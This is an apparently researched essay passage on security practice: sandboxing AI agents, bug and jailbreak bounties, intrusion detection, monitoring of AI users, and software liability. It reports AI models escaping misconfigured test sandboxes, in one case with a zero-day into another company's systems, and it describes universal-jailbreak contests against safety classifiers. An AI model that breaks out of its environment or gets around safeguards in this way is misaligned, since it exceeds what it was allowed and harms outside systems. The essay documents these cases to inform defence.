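All these rates come from sandboxes with a way out, so they don't measure how often an agent could break out of a sound one. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also cut the rate at which agents reached outside by up to 96% with simple measures, which included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model. But such rules work only if the model follows them, whereas OpenSSH's worker cannot read the secret key whether or not it follows instructions.

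Real incidents have mostly involved badly configured sandboxes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts a more alarming case, in which several OpenAI models used a zero-day to break out of an isolated test environment and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

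Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no case of a model breaking through the company's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, though models did exploit configuration mistakes. An outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated low in severity. The company has moved its riskiest security tests to stronger isolation and now has unreleased models try to escape it, so that engineers can patch any flaws the models find.

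A sandbox helps much less when the harm comes from information. It can stop an agent from connecting to a water utility's network. But a working exploit or instructions for making a pathogen would reach the user through the channel the service exists to provide, and the user could act on them anywhere. Chrome's designers faced a mild version of this problem with phishing, in which a fake page tricks people into typing their passwords. They excluded phishing from the sandbox's goals because a renderer has to be able to show things to the user.

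Developers therefore rely on classifiers and vetted access. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model but differ in these two controls, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

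## Bug bounties and paid vulnerability discovery

Software makers employ people to look for flaws in their products, but outsiders also find flaws and can sell them to criminals or spy agencies. A bug bounty is a software maker's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws to it instead. AI developers now make similar offers for jailbreaks.

### How a bounty works

The company first publishes a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. A bank might include its phone app but exclude attacks that overload its servers. Breaking into someone else's computer without permission is a crime in most countries, whatever the motive, so the company also offers safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. *The State of Bug Bounty* (2015), an industry report, includes freedom from the risk of prosecution in its definition of a bounty.

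When a report arrives, employees reproduce the flaw, check whether anyone has reported it before and judge how severe it is. The payment depends on the severity, and usually only the first person to report a flaw is paid.

The finder normally keeps the flaw secret until the company has released a patch, a practice called coordinated disclosure. A company could abuse this by never releasing one, so many finders set a deadline. Google's Project Zero publishes the details after 90 days if there is no patch. If the patch comes out in time, the team waits 30 days after its release so that customers can install it. An organization can also accept reports without paying for them, and the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* includes a sample policy.

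Netscape started the first well-known bounty in 1995, with cash and merchandise for people who found flaws in a test version of its browser. Mozilla began paying for Firefox flaws in 2004 and Google for Chrome flaws in 2010. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd then made bounties much easier to run by handling reports and payments for other organizations. In 2016 HackerOne ran "Hack the Pentagon" for the US Defense Department. According to Tech Monitor, a follow-up for the Army produced 118 valid reports for about $100,000, and one for the Air Force produced 207 for just over $130,000. In the year to June 2025, Microsoft paid $17 million in bounties, and programs on HackerOne paid $81 million over roughly the same period.

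### What Google and Mozilla got for their money

The best-known study of bounties, *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), uses three years of records from the Chrome and Firefox programs to compare the rewards with the flaws that each browser's makers had patched. The average rewards in the table are calculated from the totals.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
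|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | $580,000 | $570,000 |
| Number of rewards | 501 | 190 |
| Average reward | $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

Each program cost a little over $500 a day, about what Finifter and colleagues assumed one security engineer would cost, including overheads. To match the Chrome bounty, that engineer would have had to find 167 flaws a year. The researchers concluded that bounties were between two and 100 times as cost-effective as hiring experts to find vulnerabilities. The comparison somewhat favors bounties because it leaves out the wages of the employees who checked the reports. A hired engineer can also review designs and examine parts of the software that no outsider finds interesting. But a company would struggle to hire as varied a group of people, since most of those who earned a reward earned only one.

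Firefox had far more critical-severity flaws than Chrome, which Finifter and colleagues attribute to the browsers' different architectures. Firefox did not yet have an equivalent of Chrome's sandbox, so Mozilla was partly paying to find flaws that a better design would have made less dangerous.

### Why people report flaws

Higher rewards attract few extra reports. Sridhar and Ng (2021) analyzed a large set of HackerOne's private data and estimated that the number of valid reports has a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 at the median. Doubling the reward would therefore multiply the number of reports by 2^0.1 to 2^0.2, an increase of only about 7% to 15%. Many finders evidently also want experience, a reputation or a job. Ng worked at HackerOne, which benefits if small companies believe they can afford a bounty, but the result gives customers little reason to pay more.

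The rarest skills may be an exception. Someone who can break into a current iPhone has far more money at stake than someone who finds a typical website bug, because exploit brokers offer millions of dollars for such attacks. Apple raised its top reward to $2 million, before bonuses, in late 2025. But brokers want reliable, secret exploits, while software makers will often pay for a bug that nobody has yet turned into an exploit. Most bounty hunters therefore have nothing a broker would buy. The few who do must weigh the extra money against the harm the buyer may cause and the risk that the broker pays less than advertised.

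What a bounty covers probably affects where researchers look more than how much it pays. If a company pays for flaws in its website but not in its update server, it will mostly receive reports about the website, even though an attacker would much rather compromise the update server. A low number of reports is also hard to interpret. Sridhar and Ng found that programs receive fewer valid reports as they get older, which could mean that few flaws are left or that researchers have lost interest. Knowing how many hours people spent looking would help distinguish between these explanations, as it would with the flaw counts for OpenBSD, but bounty programs rarely record those hours.

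Reporting a flaw also does not fix it. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that large software companies set up for free software, gave 80% of its money to people who found flaws and 20% to repairs, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. That split made sense when flaws were harder to find than to fix.

### Reports written by AI

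curl, a free program for transferring data over networks, runs in phones, cars and televisions and has about 30 billion installations. It started its bounty in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, more than 15% of the reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the figure fell below 5%, as people began sending in flaws that a chatbot had invented. The small security team now had to read at least 20 reports for each real flaw, instead of six or seven.

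Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, tried several remedies. According to LWN, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little. He considered charging a fee for each report but rejected it as too complicated and likely to put off honest people. At the end of January 2026 he stopped paying for reports.

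Stenberg suspected that the bounty money was attracting the junk reports. But HackerOne's figures showed that reports to other free software projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or declined slightly, so money cannot have been the whole cause.

The junk reports did stop after curl ended its payments. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that nearly every report still showed signs of AI, but most were now very good and about 15–16% were again real vulnerabilities. Maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and many other projects told him they saw the same trend. AI tools had improved over the same months, so ending the payments cannot be the only reason. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, about twice the 2025 rate (Stenberg, *The pressure*). That works out to roughly one real vulnerability a week, for which curl paid nothing.

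The good reports were a heavier burden than the junk, because each real flaw needs a patch and a public advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them, and his wife became worried about his hours. In July 2026 the project refused all vulnerability reports, except from customers who pay for support, so that its maintainers could rest.

Since October 26, curl has told people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, according to Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments*. That ends coordinated disclosure for more than 90% of submissions, judging by recent ones. Stenberg concedes that attackers get slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but he hopes that more people will help with the work. People still report serious flaws privately. In September, an Anthropic employee using the company's scanning tool reported one of the worst in years, a use-after-free that could in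 rare conditions let a hostile server run its own code.

Other programs cut back in 2026. The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new submissions because AI was finding flaws faster than free software projects could fix them. This ended rewards for Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, because its volunteers had no budget of their own. In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty, a pause meant to last until the end of the year. Google called many of the automated submissions invalid, and in March it had complained of invented bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

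Google's program filled with invalid reports while it was still paying for them, and curl's reports improved while it was not paying. This fits Stenberg's suspicion about money, although two programs are not much evidence. Bounties are still on offer elsewhere. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have tightened their vetting and added AI tools to filter reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. OpenAI raised its top reward for ordinary security flaws to $172,000 in November, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). A company with a large security staff has enough people to read the reports, while a volunteer project may be better off without rewards.

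### Bounties for jailbreaks

AI companies run separate bounties for jailbreaks, mostly universal ones. Participants receive a fixed list of forbidden questions, on topics such as biological weapons, and try to find one method that gets the model to answer all of them.

| Program | Target | Task | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ten questions | $15,000 |
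| Anthropic, February 2025 | Improved classifiers | Eight levels | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A verified universal jailbreak | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Five questions | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| OpenAI, from July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | OpenAI's biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

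Anthropic reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months on the first program, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests for Anthropic to have sold it. For the second program, the company used a more permissive version and opened the test to the public for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat messages, and Anthropic estimated the effort at 3,700 hours. Four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and shared $55,000.

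Anthropic published how many hours participants worked, which makes these results more informative than those of most software bounties. Each person spent only about 16 hours on average in the first test and 11 in the second, while a determined attacker could spend months.

OpenAI's rules are stricter. In its GPT-5.5 bounty, a single prompt had to get answers to all five questions in a new chat without triggering the moderation system. Participants had to apply, and those accepted signed a confidentiality agreement covering prompts, answers and findings, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026). Outsiders therefore learn what participants found only if OpenAI discloses it.

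The full prize for GPT-5.5 went only to the first person to find a universal jailbreak. If 100 equally skilled people compete for $25,000, each wins $250 on average, and once somebody has won, the others have little reason to continue. Such a contest can show that at least one universal jailbreak exists, but it provides very little evidence of how many there are. The standing program that OpenAI (2026) announced in July is better designed because people can keep searching as the safeguards change. Its $50,000 reward is still less than a third of what OpenAI offers for the worst ordinary security flaw, although a universal jailbreak for biological weapons could do much more damage.

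Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for cybersecurity jailbreaks when Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026. It also published a list of what the model's classifiers are and are not meant to block, which gives researchers something like the scope of a software bounty. Anthropic and other companies are drafting a severity scale with five levels, from "informational" to "critical". People who find jailbreaks in other vendors' models may have nowhere to report them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods) reviewed the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established channel for reporting flaws. Many of the vendors that do have one exclude jailbreaks.

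### Disclosing a jailbreak

British officials have tried to adapt the rules of software disclosure to AI. *From bugs to bypasses*, a 2025 post by the UK AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, covers paid and unpaid programs for reporting ways around AI safeguards. The two agencies broadly welcomed the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Professional Security, the practices the agencies suggest draw partly on the institute's experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents. The agencies also warned that a company that hasn't prepared properly might mishandle the reports it receives.

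A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, since developers train them on similar text and in similar ways. Software has a similar problem when many products share a faulty library, and coordinators then privately warn all the makers before anyone publishes the flaw. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement could hinder such warnings, because a participant whose prompt also works on Claude may need OpenAI's permission to tell Anthropic. Contests that cover several developers avoid some of this problem. The security company Gray Swan started one in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

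A disclosure deadline is also harder to set for AI. Project Zero gives vendors 90 days on the assumption that a patch can close the hole, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that repairs to machine-learning systems often close it only partly and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. When a repair blocks a technique in most cases but not all, as Anthropic's did for Fable 5, nobody can say what percentage of cases it must block before the finder should be free to publish. A deadline for the company to answer the finder and test its repair would make more sense.

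Publishing a jailbreak has different risks from publishing a software flaw. Rescorla's objection about customers who are slow to patch does not apply to a hosted model, but the same prompt may work on a competitor's model or on one that people have downloaded. To prove that a jailbreak works, the finder also has to show the answers it produced, and if those would help someone make a pathogen, they remain just as useful after the developer has fixed the model.

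## Detecting and containing attackers who get in

Even a company that pays for bug reports and installs every patch will sometimes have an intruder on its network. A patch does little against someone who logs in with a real password. In 2011 the American defense contractor Lockheed Martin noticed someone using another person's valid login details. According to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013), the security team almost missed the intruder, whom it first took for a new member of the department.

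Many security teams now plan as if some attackers are already inside, an approach called "assume breach". They still try to keep attackers out, but they also spend money on detecting intruders, limiting where they can go and removing them before they do serious damage.

### The kill chain

The best-known model of an intrusion comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of Lockheed Martin. They objected that the usual response to a break-in started only after the attacker had succeeded, and assumed that every break-in resulted from a fixable flaw. They divided an intrusion into seven phases and called the sequence a kill chain, a term from military targeting.

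1. Reconnaissance. The attacker chooses targets, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization. The attacker packs an exploit and a remote-control program into an ordinary-looking file, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery. The file reaches the victim by email, through a website or on a USB stick.
4. Exploitation. The exploit runs the attacker's code, or the victim runs it by mistake.
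5. Installation. The code installs a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to return.
6. Command and control. The backdoor contacts the attacker's server for instructions.
7. Actions on objectives. The attacker steals or damages data, or moves on to other machines.

The attacker has to complete every phase of the kill chain, so the defender can stop the intrusion at any one of them. This reverses the imbalance Schell had complained about, in which a designer must find all the holes while the enemy needs only one. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and in doing so discovered a zero-day. In March the group got past those defenses by changing its packaging and delivery, but it reused the exploit, which the defenders now knew. By June the defenders had protections at every phase from weaponization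 to command and control.

Hutchins and colleagues went too far in concluding that attackers have no inherent advantage. Their model relies on attackers reusing their tools because new ones are expensive, and AI has made new ones cheap. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, which the company links to Russia, that had AI agents check whether security products recognized its malware and, if so, rewrite it until they no longer did. Such a group used to lose a tool when defenders added a new detection rule, but now it may need only some computing time to make the tool undetectable again.

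### One intrusion, step by step

A clerk at an engineering firm might visit a hijacked website and install what looks like a browser update. Because the clerk runs the program voluntarily, the attacker needs no software flaw. The firm could prevent this by letting its computers run only approved programs. Other attackers telephone an employee and persuade them to grant access. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), such calls began 11% of the intrusions the company investigated in 2025, compared with 6% for email phishing.

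The fake update now installs a backdoor. Endpoint monitoring software on the clerk's computer records which programs start, what they change and which servers they contact. It can raise an alarm when a supposed browser update starts collecting passwords, and it can cut the computer off from the network. The firm also needs to send its logs to a separate machine immediately, because intruders often delete the local copies.

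Next, the attacker uses the clerk's password to look for the firm's designs. Network segmentation divides the network into zones, so that a computer in the accounts department cannot connect to the engineering servers. Zero trust drops the older assumption that anyone inside the network belongs there. Each time someone asks for a file or a service, the system checks who they are, which device they are using and whether they have permission. Anderson's second requirement for a reference monitor was that it check every access. Zero trust applies this requirement to a whole company, although the checking software is far too large to meet his third.

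Ordinary controls inside a network can also block an attacker who has already got far into it. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* describes an attacker who tried to plant backdoors by changing the files that configure the victim's cloud systems. A rule protecting those files from unauthorized changes stopped this part of the attack.

Finally, the attacker copies the designs, encrypts the firm's files, or does both. An alarm on unusually large transfers may interrupt the copying. Backups don't help with stolen files, but they let the firm restore encrypted ones without paying a ransom, so ransomware groups attack the backups first. Help Net Security reports one case in which attackers wiped millions of backup objects from cloud storage and dozens of local backups. Mandiant advises companies to keep backups that nobody can alter and to manage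 them through separate accounts, so that an attacker with one stolen administrator password cannot destroy both the files and the backups.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is how long an intruder is inside a network before being detected. Each year, Mandiant publishes the median dwell time for the intrusions it investigates.

| Year | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days |
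| 2012 | 243 days |
| 2013 | 229 days |
| 2023 | 10 days |
| 2024 | 11 days |
| 2025 | 14 days |

Ransomware accounts for some of the drop from 416 days to 14, because extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid, while spies try to stay hidden. In 2024, according to Google Cloud, the median was 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, 10 when the organization found them and 26 when an outsider alerted it. If an investigator has nine espionage cases that each lasted more than 100 days and then takes on ten ransomware cases of five days each, the median falls to five days, though nobody has caught a spy any sooner. A ransom note is also a poor form of detection because it arrives after the damage is done.

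The median for espionage cases in 2025 was 122 days. Mandiant's *M-Trends*, the early report with the 416-day figure, concentrated on advanced attackers, so 122 days is probably the fairer comparison, and it is still less than a third of the earlier figure. Victims have also become much better at finding intruders themselves, with 52% doing so in 2025, up from 6% in the early report. All these figures come from Mandiant's own investigations and leave out intruders whom nobody has found yet.

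The longest intrusions tend to involve devices that nobody monitors. Routers, hypervisors and the gateways that let employees connect from home often cannot run endpoint monitoring software. An intruder on a router may not need to go further, because passwords and other data pass through it. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies install on such equipment, lasted 393 days on average. Many organizations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover the backdoor, they have deleted the evidence of how it got there.

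North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities and so start with a legitimate account, raise the median too. Their own median was also 122 days.

### The race between harm and response

Criminals have also become faster. Some groups specialize in breaking in and then hand over the access to another group, which steals data or deploys ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets, but now it often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The damage still takes longer than 22 seconds, and in one case about 70 minutes passed before the second group started work. But security teams can no longer put off dealing with an infection because it looks minor.

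Detection prevents a particular harm only if

time to harm > time to detect + time to respond.

A September 2026 attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer organization that reports flaws to software makers, shows how the terms differ. *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attackers used AI agents and two zero-days in the institute's helpdesk software to take full control of that system within seconds. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports that the security firm Symantec calculated that detection took 19 minutes. The response began 19 hours later, and containing the attack took another nine hours.

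By then the attackers had already taken the volunteers' email addresses and other data. The institute did stop them before they harmed the rest of its network, and it credits segmentation and its response team for this. Segmentation helps by lengthening the time attackers need to do harm. Better detection would have helped very little, since detection took only about 1% of the 28 hours.

Some attacks finish much sooner. Alger (2026) describes a May attack in which an AI agent stole cloud credentials, used them to find a key to another machine and copied a database, all in under an hour. A team that responds after 19 hours cannot stop such an attack, however good its alarms are. It would have to let software isolate machines automatically and accept that the software will sometimes cut off an innocent employee.

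### Monitoring the users of AI models

The people AI providers are trying to catch have valid accounts, as the intruder at Lockheed Martin did. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company investigates them. Detection tools, employees or outside partners identify suspicious activity, and investigators read the records to work out what the user was doing and, if possible, who they were. Anthropic bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers and sometimes passes information to governments and other companies.

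The reported numbers of malicious networks and accounts are small for services with so many users. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks from February 2024 to October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. In early 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and accounts belonging to romance scammers, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

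AI providers have a great advantage over a company searching its own network, because their users explain what they want. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports. But a single provider often sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the company began investigating a scam network in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp.

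### Misuse over weeks and misuse in one answer

Monitoring works best against people who need the model for a long time, because investigators have many chances to notice a pattern and a ban leaves the work unfinished. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a researcher who had used its models for several weeks, over thousands of messages, to plan experiments that would adapt a dangerous bird flu virus to mammals. Its classifiers had blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, which Anthropic estimates gave only limited help.

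Another customer used Claude Opus 5 for about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, disable the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The request came through a reseller whose account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. To interrupt the work, an investigator would have had to pick out this customer within the hour.

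In the extreme case, a user needs a single answer, such as a working exploit or the missing step in a laboratory procedure, and gets it within seconds. Only refusal training and classifiers act early enough to withhold it.

Monitoring can still help after a single harmful answer if the user needs time to act on it. Making a pathogen takes laboratory work, so if the company knows who the user is, it might be able to alert the authorities before anyone is harmed. A user who gets an exploit could attack within minutes.

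### Bans and vetted access

AI companies often don't know who is using their models. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Some of these virologists worked on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The operator was back within days and soon had subscriptions under new identities. It also changed the platform to send biology questions to another company's more permissive model if Claude would refuse them.

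An intruder expelled from a company's network has to find another way in, but a banned AI user may need only a new email address and a payment card to return. Fake accounts are available in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 of them to three Chinese AI developers that were copying Claude's abilities. Other users steal legitimate customers' access keys, so their requests look like the customers' own. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

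Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return. Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when an account shows signs of being resold or used from a country the company does not serve, and it bans those who fail. For the most sensitive biological work, Anthropic argues that the only safe option is to limit access to vetted users, because a classifier cannot determine a user's intentions.

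The argument holds for classifiers, but vetting has a similar weakness. It can confirm that someone works at a real laboratory without showing what the work is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons program, in which most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. North Korea's IT workers also had to pass an employer's checks to be hired.

Apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. This is encouraging, but the report can only cover misuse that Anthropic detected.

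### What monitoring costs in privacy

To find a pattern across weeks of messages, a provider has to keep them, and sometimes an employee has to read them. People discuss illnesses, lawsuits and trade secrets with AI models. Governments can also request any records that exist, and Anthropic publishes reports on these requests every six months.

Anthropic's September report illustrates how much investigators can see. The company found that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. The requests contained a Chinese company's internal plans and working passwords for a Russian government database. The people who typed them probably didn't know that Anthropic would receive them.

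Most people who come under suspicion are doing nothing wrong. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Some business customers have agreements that nobody will store their conversations. A law firm has good reason to want one, but the chikungunya platform used a service that stored no conversations to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary for safe access to advanced biological abilities. A provider could require retention only for the riskiest abilities, whose users would have to identify themselves anyway, and let the law firm keep its agreement.

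## Who pays for insecure software

Patches, sandboxes and monitoring all cost money, and the company best placed to pay for them often loses little if it doesn't. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), argued that such incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. (Ross Anderson worked at Cambridge University. The author of the 1972 report was James Anderson.)

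### Costs that fall on other people

Ross Anderson gives cash machine fraud as an example. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless, and widespread fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud although they spent less on security. Four countries are a small sample, but a lack of money clearly didn't cause the European banks' security problems.

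Anderson expects problems wherever the party that could protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. He cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using their home computers against Amazon or Microsoft.

Suppose a company sells a million home security cameras, all with the same factory password. Giving each camera its own password would cost $2 apiece, or $2 million. If the company doesn't bother, attackers will take over 50,000 of the cameras and use them to flood websites with traffic until the sites go down. The losses (all figures are invented) might be:

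| Who loses | Amount |
|---|---|
| The camera company, in returns and support calls | $300,000 |
| Owners of hijacked cameras, at $10 each in wasted time | $500,000 |
| Website owners | $10 million |

The company is $1.7 million better off shipping the flaw than fixing it, while everyone else loses $10.5 million. Fixing it would be cheaper for the company only if it had to pay more than about a sixth of those losses. Its customers are unlikely to punish it because 95% of them never have a problem, and the website owners were never its customers.

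### Shipping first and selling to buyers who cannot judge

A software platform becomes more valuable as more people use it. The first copy may cost millions to produce, and later copies almost nothing. Users who have built their work around one platform also find it expensive to switch. One company therefore tends to win most of the market, and releasing early can matter more than quality. Anderson considered it perfectly rational for a company to think "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A platform also has to attract programmers, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson therefore did not expect platform owners to adopt a small security core soon. These incentives help explain why the market for verified kernels failed.

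Buyers can't reward secure products by paying more for them, because they can't tell which products are secure. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers start by offering the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad cars are on offer and the price falls to $1,000. A software company that spends heavily on security has the same trouble charging for it.

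Independent evaluation ought to help, but evaluators paid by vendors have a conflict of interest. Under the Orange Book, the US government tested products that it meant to use itself. European governments later let vendors choose and pay their own evaluators, and the international Common Criteria kept that arrangement, so a vendor could look for the evaluator who asked the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found the Common Criteria approach satisfactory in none of them, though disputed cases are not a fair sample.

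### Whether buyers wanted more security

Lampson, who worked at Microsoft, argued in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2000) that people bought little security because they had seen little damage. He observed that customers complained about insecure products but would not pay much, give up many features or accept much inconvenience to get better ones. He thought this was mostly sensible. If a loss would cost $1,000 to repair and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, it is worth spending about $10 a year to prevent it. Most house locks are easy to break, but people accept them because the police catch enough burglars.

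If Lampson was right, people should buy more security as damage rises, and to some extent they did. In a later version of the paper, Lampson reported that virus attacks had increased and that people had become more willing to buy firewalls and install patches. Microsoft was also tightening its systems, which made them somewhat less convenient, though Lampson did not find the changes dramatic.

But buyers count only their own losses. Each camera owner in the example has a 5% chance of losing $10, so the flaw costs that owner 50 cents on average, and a better password isn't worth an extra $2. Even if every buyer calculates this correctly, the websites will still lose $10 million. More experience of attacks would not fix that, because the people who gain the experience don't choose the cameras.

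### How vendors avoided the bill, and why some improved anyway

Software usually comes with a licence in which the customer agrees not to hold the vendor responsible. According to GovTech's *What Is the National Cybersecurity Strategy?*, such terms protect companies like Adobe even when a flaw in the product is their fault. American courts have often enforced them. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a builder used a program with a known bug to prepare a bid, which came out $1.95 million too low. The Washington Supreme Court upheld a licence term that limited the builder's claim to the price of the software.

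A licence doesn't bind strangers, such as the website owners, but the economic loss rule often stops them from suing for negligence. The rule usually bars such claims by anyone who has lost only money, without any injury or damage to property. Judges may also regard the attacker's crime as the real cause of the loss.

Large companies improved mainly for other reasons. In 2001, the worms Code Red and Nimda embarrassed Microsoft in front of its highest-paying customers. The consultancy Gartner then advised businesses hit by both to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server, and Gates ordered his change of priorities a few months later. A company that runs its own software also bears more of the damage when that software is flawed. A flaw in a cloud provider's hypervisor endangers the provider's own machines, and its customers can take their business elsewhere. These pressures are much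 weaker on a little-known maker of cheap cameras.

### American plans for vendor liability

The Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) proposed legislation to stop powerful vendors from disclaiming all liability by contract and to hold them to a duty of care. A "safe harbor" would protect companies that followed good development practices, and developers of free components would not be liable for products that other companies built with them. The administration planned to start with a legal symposium on possible approaches, but Congress never passed such a law.

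CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, tried persuasion in the meantime. Its Secure by Design pledge of May 2024 started with 68 companies, including Microsoft and Google, according to GovCIO Media's *68 Software Firms Sign CISA's Secure-by-Design Pledge*. They promised to make progress on seven goals, such as fewer default passwords and wider use of multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The pledge is voluntary, and companies write their own progress reports. About 300 had signed by April 2025, when the two officials who led the initiative resigned, as Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reports. CISA lost more than a third of its staff that year, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026).

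The government also dropped its requirement, in place since 2022, that companies selling it software state that they followed certain secure development practices. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) cancelled the requirement in January as "unproven and burdensome" and left each agency to decide what to ask for. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Steve Lipner, who had cancelled the VAX kernel and now headed the industry group SAFECode, replied that the statements had not been especially burdensome. That is fairly damaging to the government's case because it comes from the vendors' side. Lipner also worried that vendors would now have to prepare a different statement for each agency.

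In his cyber strategy of March 2026, President Trump promised lighter regulation. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the strategy departs from the plan to shift liability to developers. At the end of 2026, American customers with complaints about insecure software therefore still had to rely mostly on their contracts and ordinary state law.

### The new European rules

The European Union has taken the opposite approach with two laws. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connects to a network or another device, from baby monitors to apps. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). A final report is due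 within 14 days of a fix becoming available. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs a single platform for these reports.

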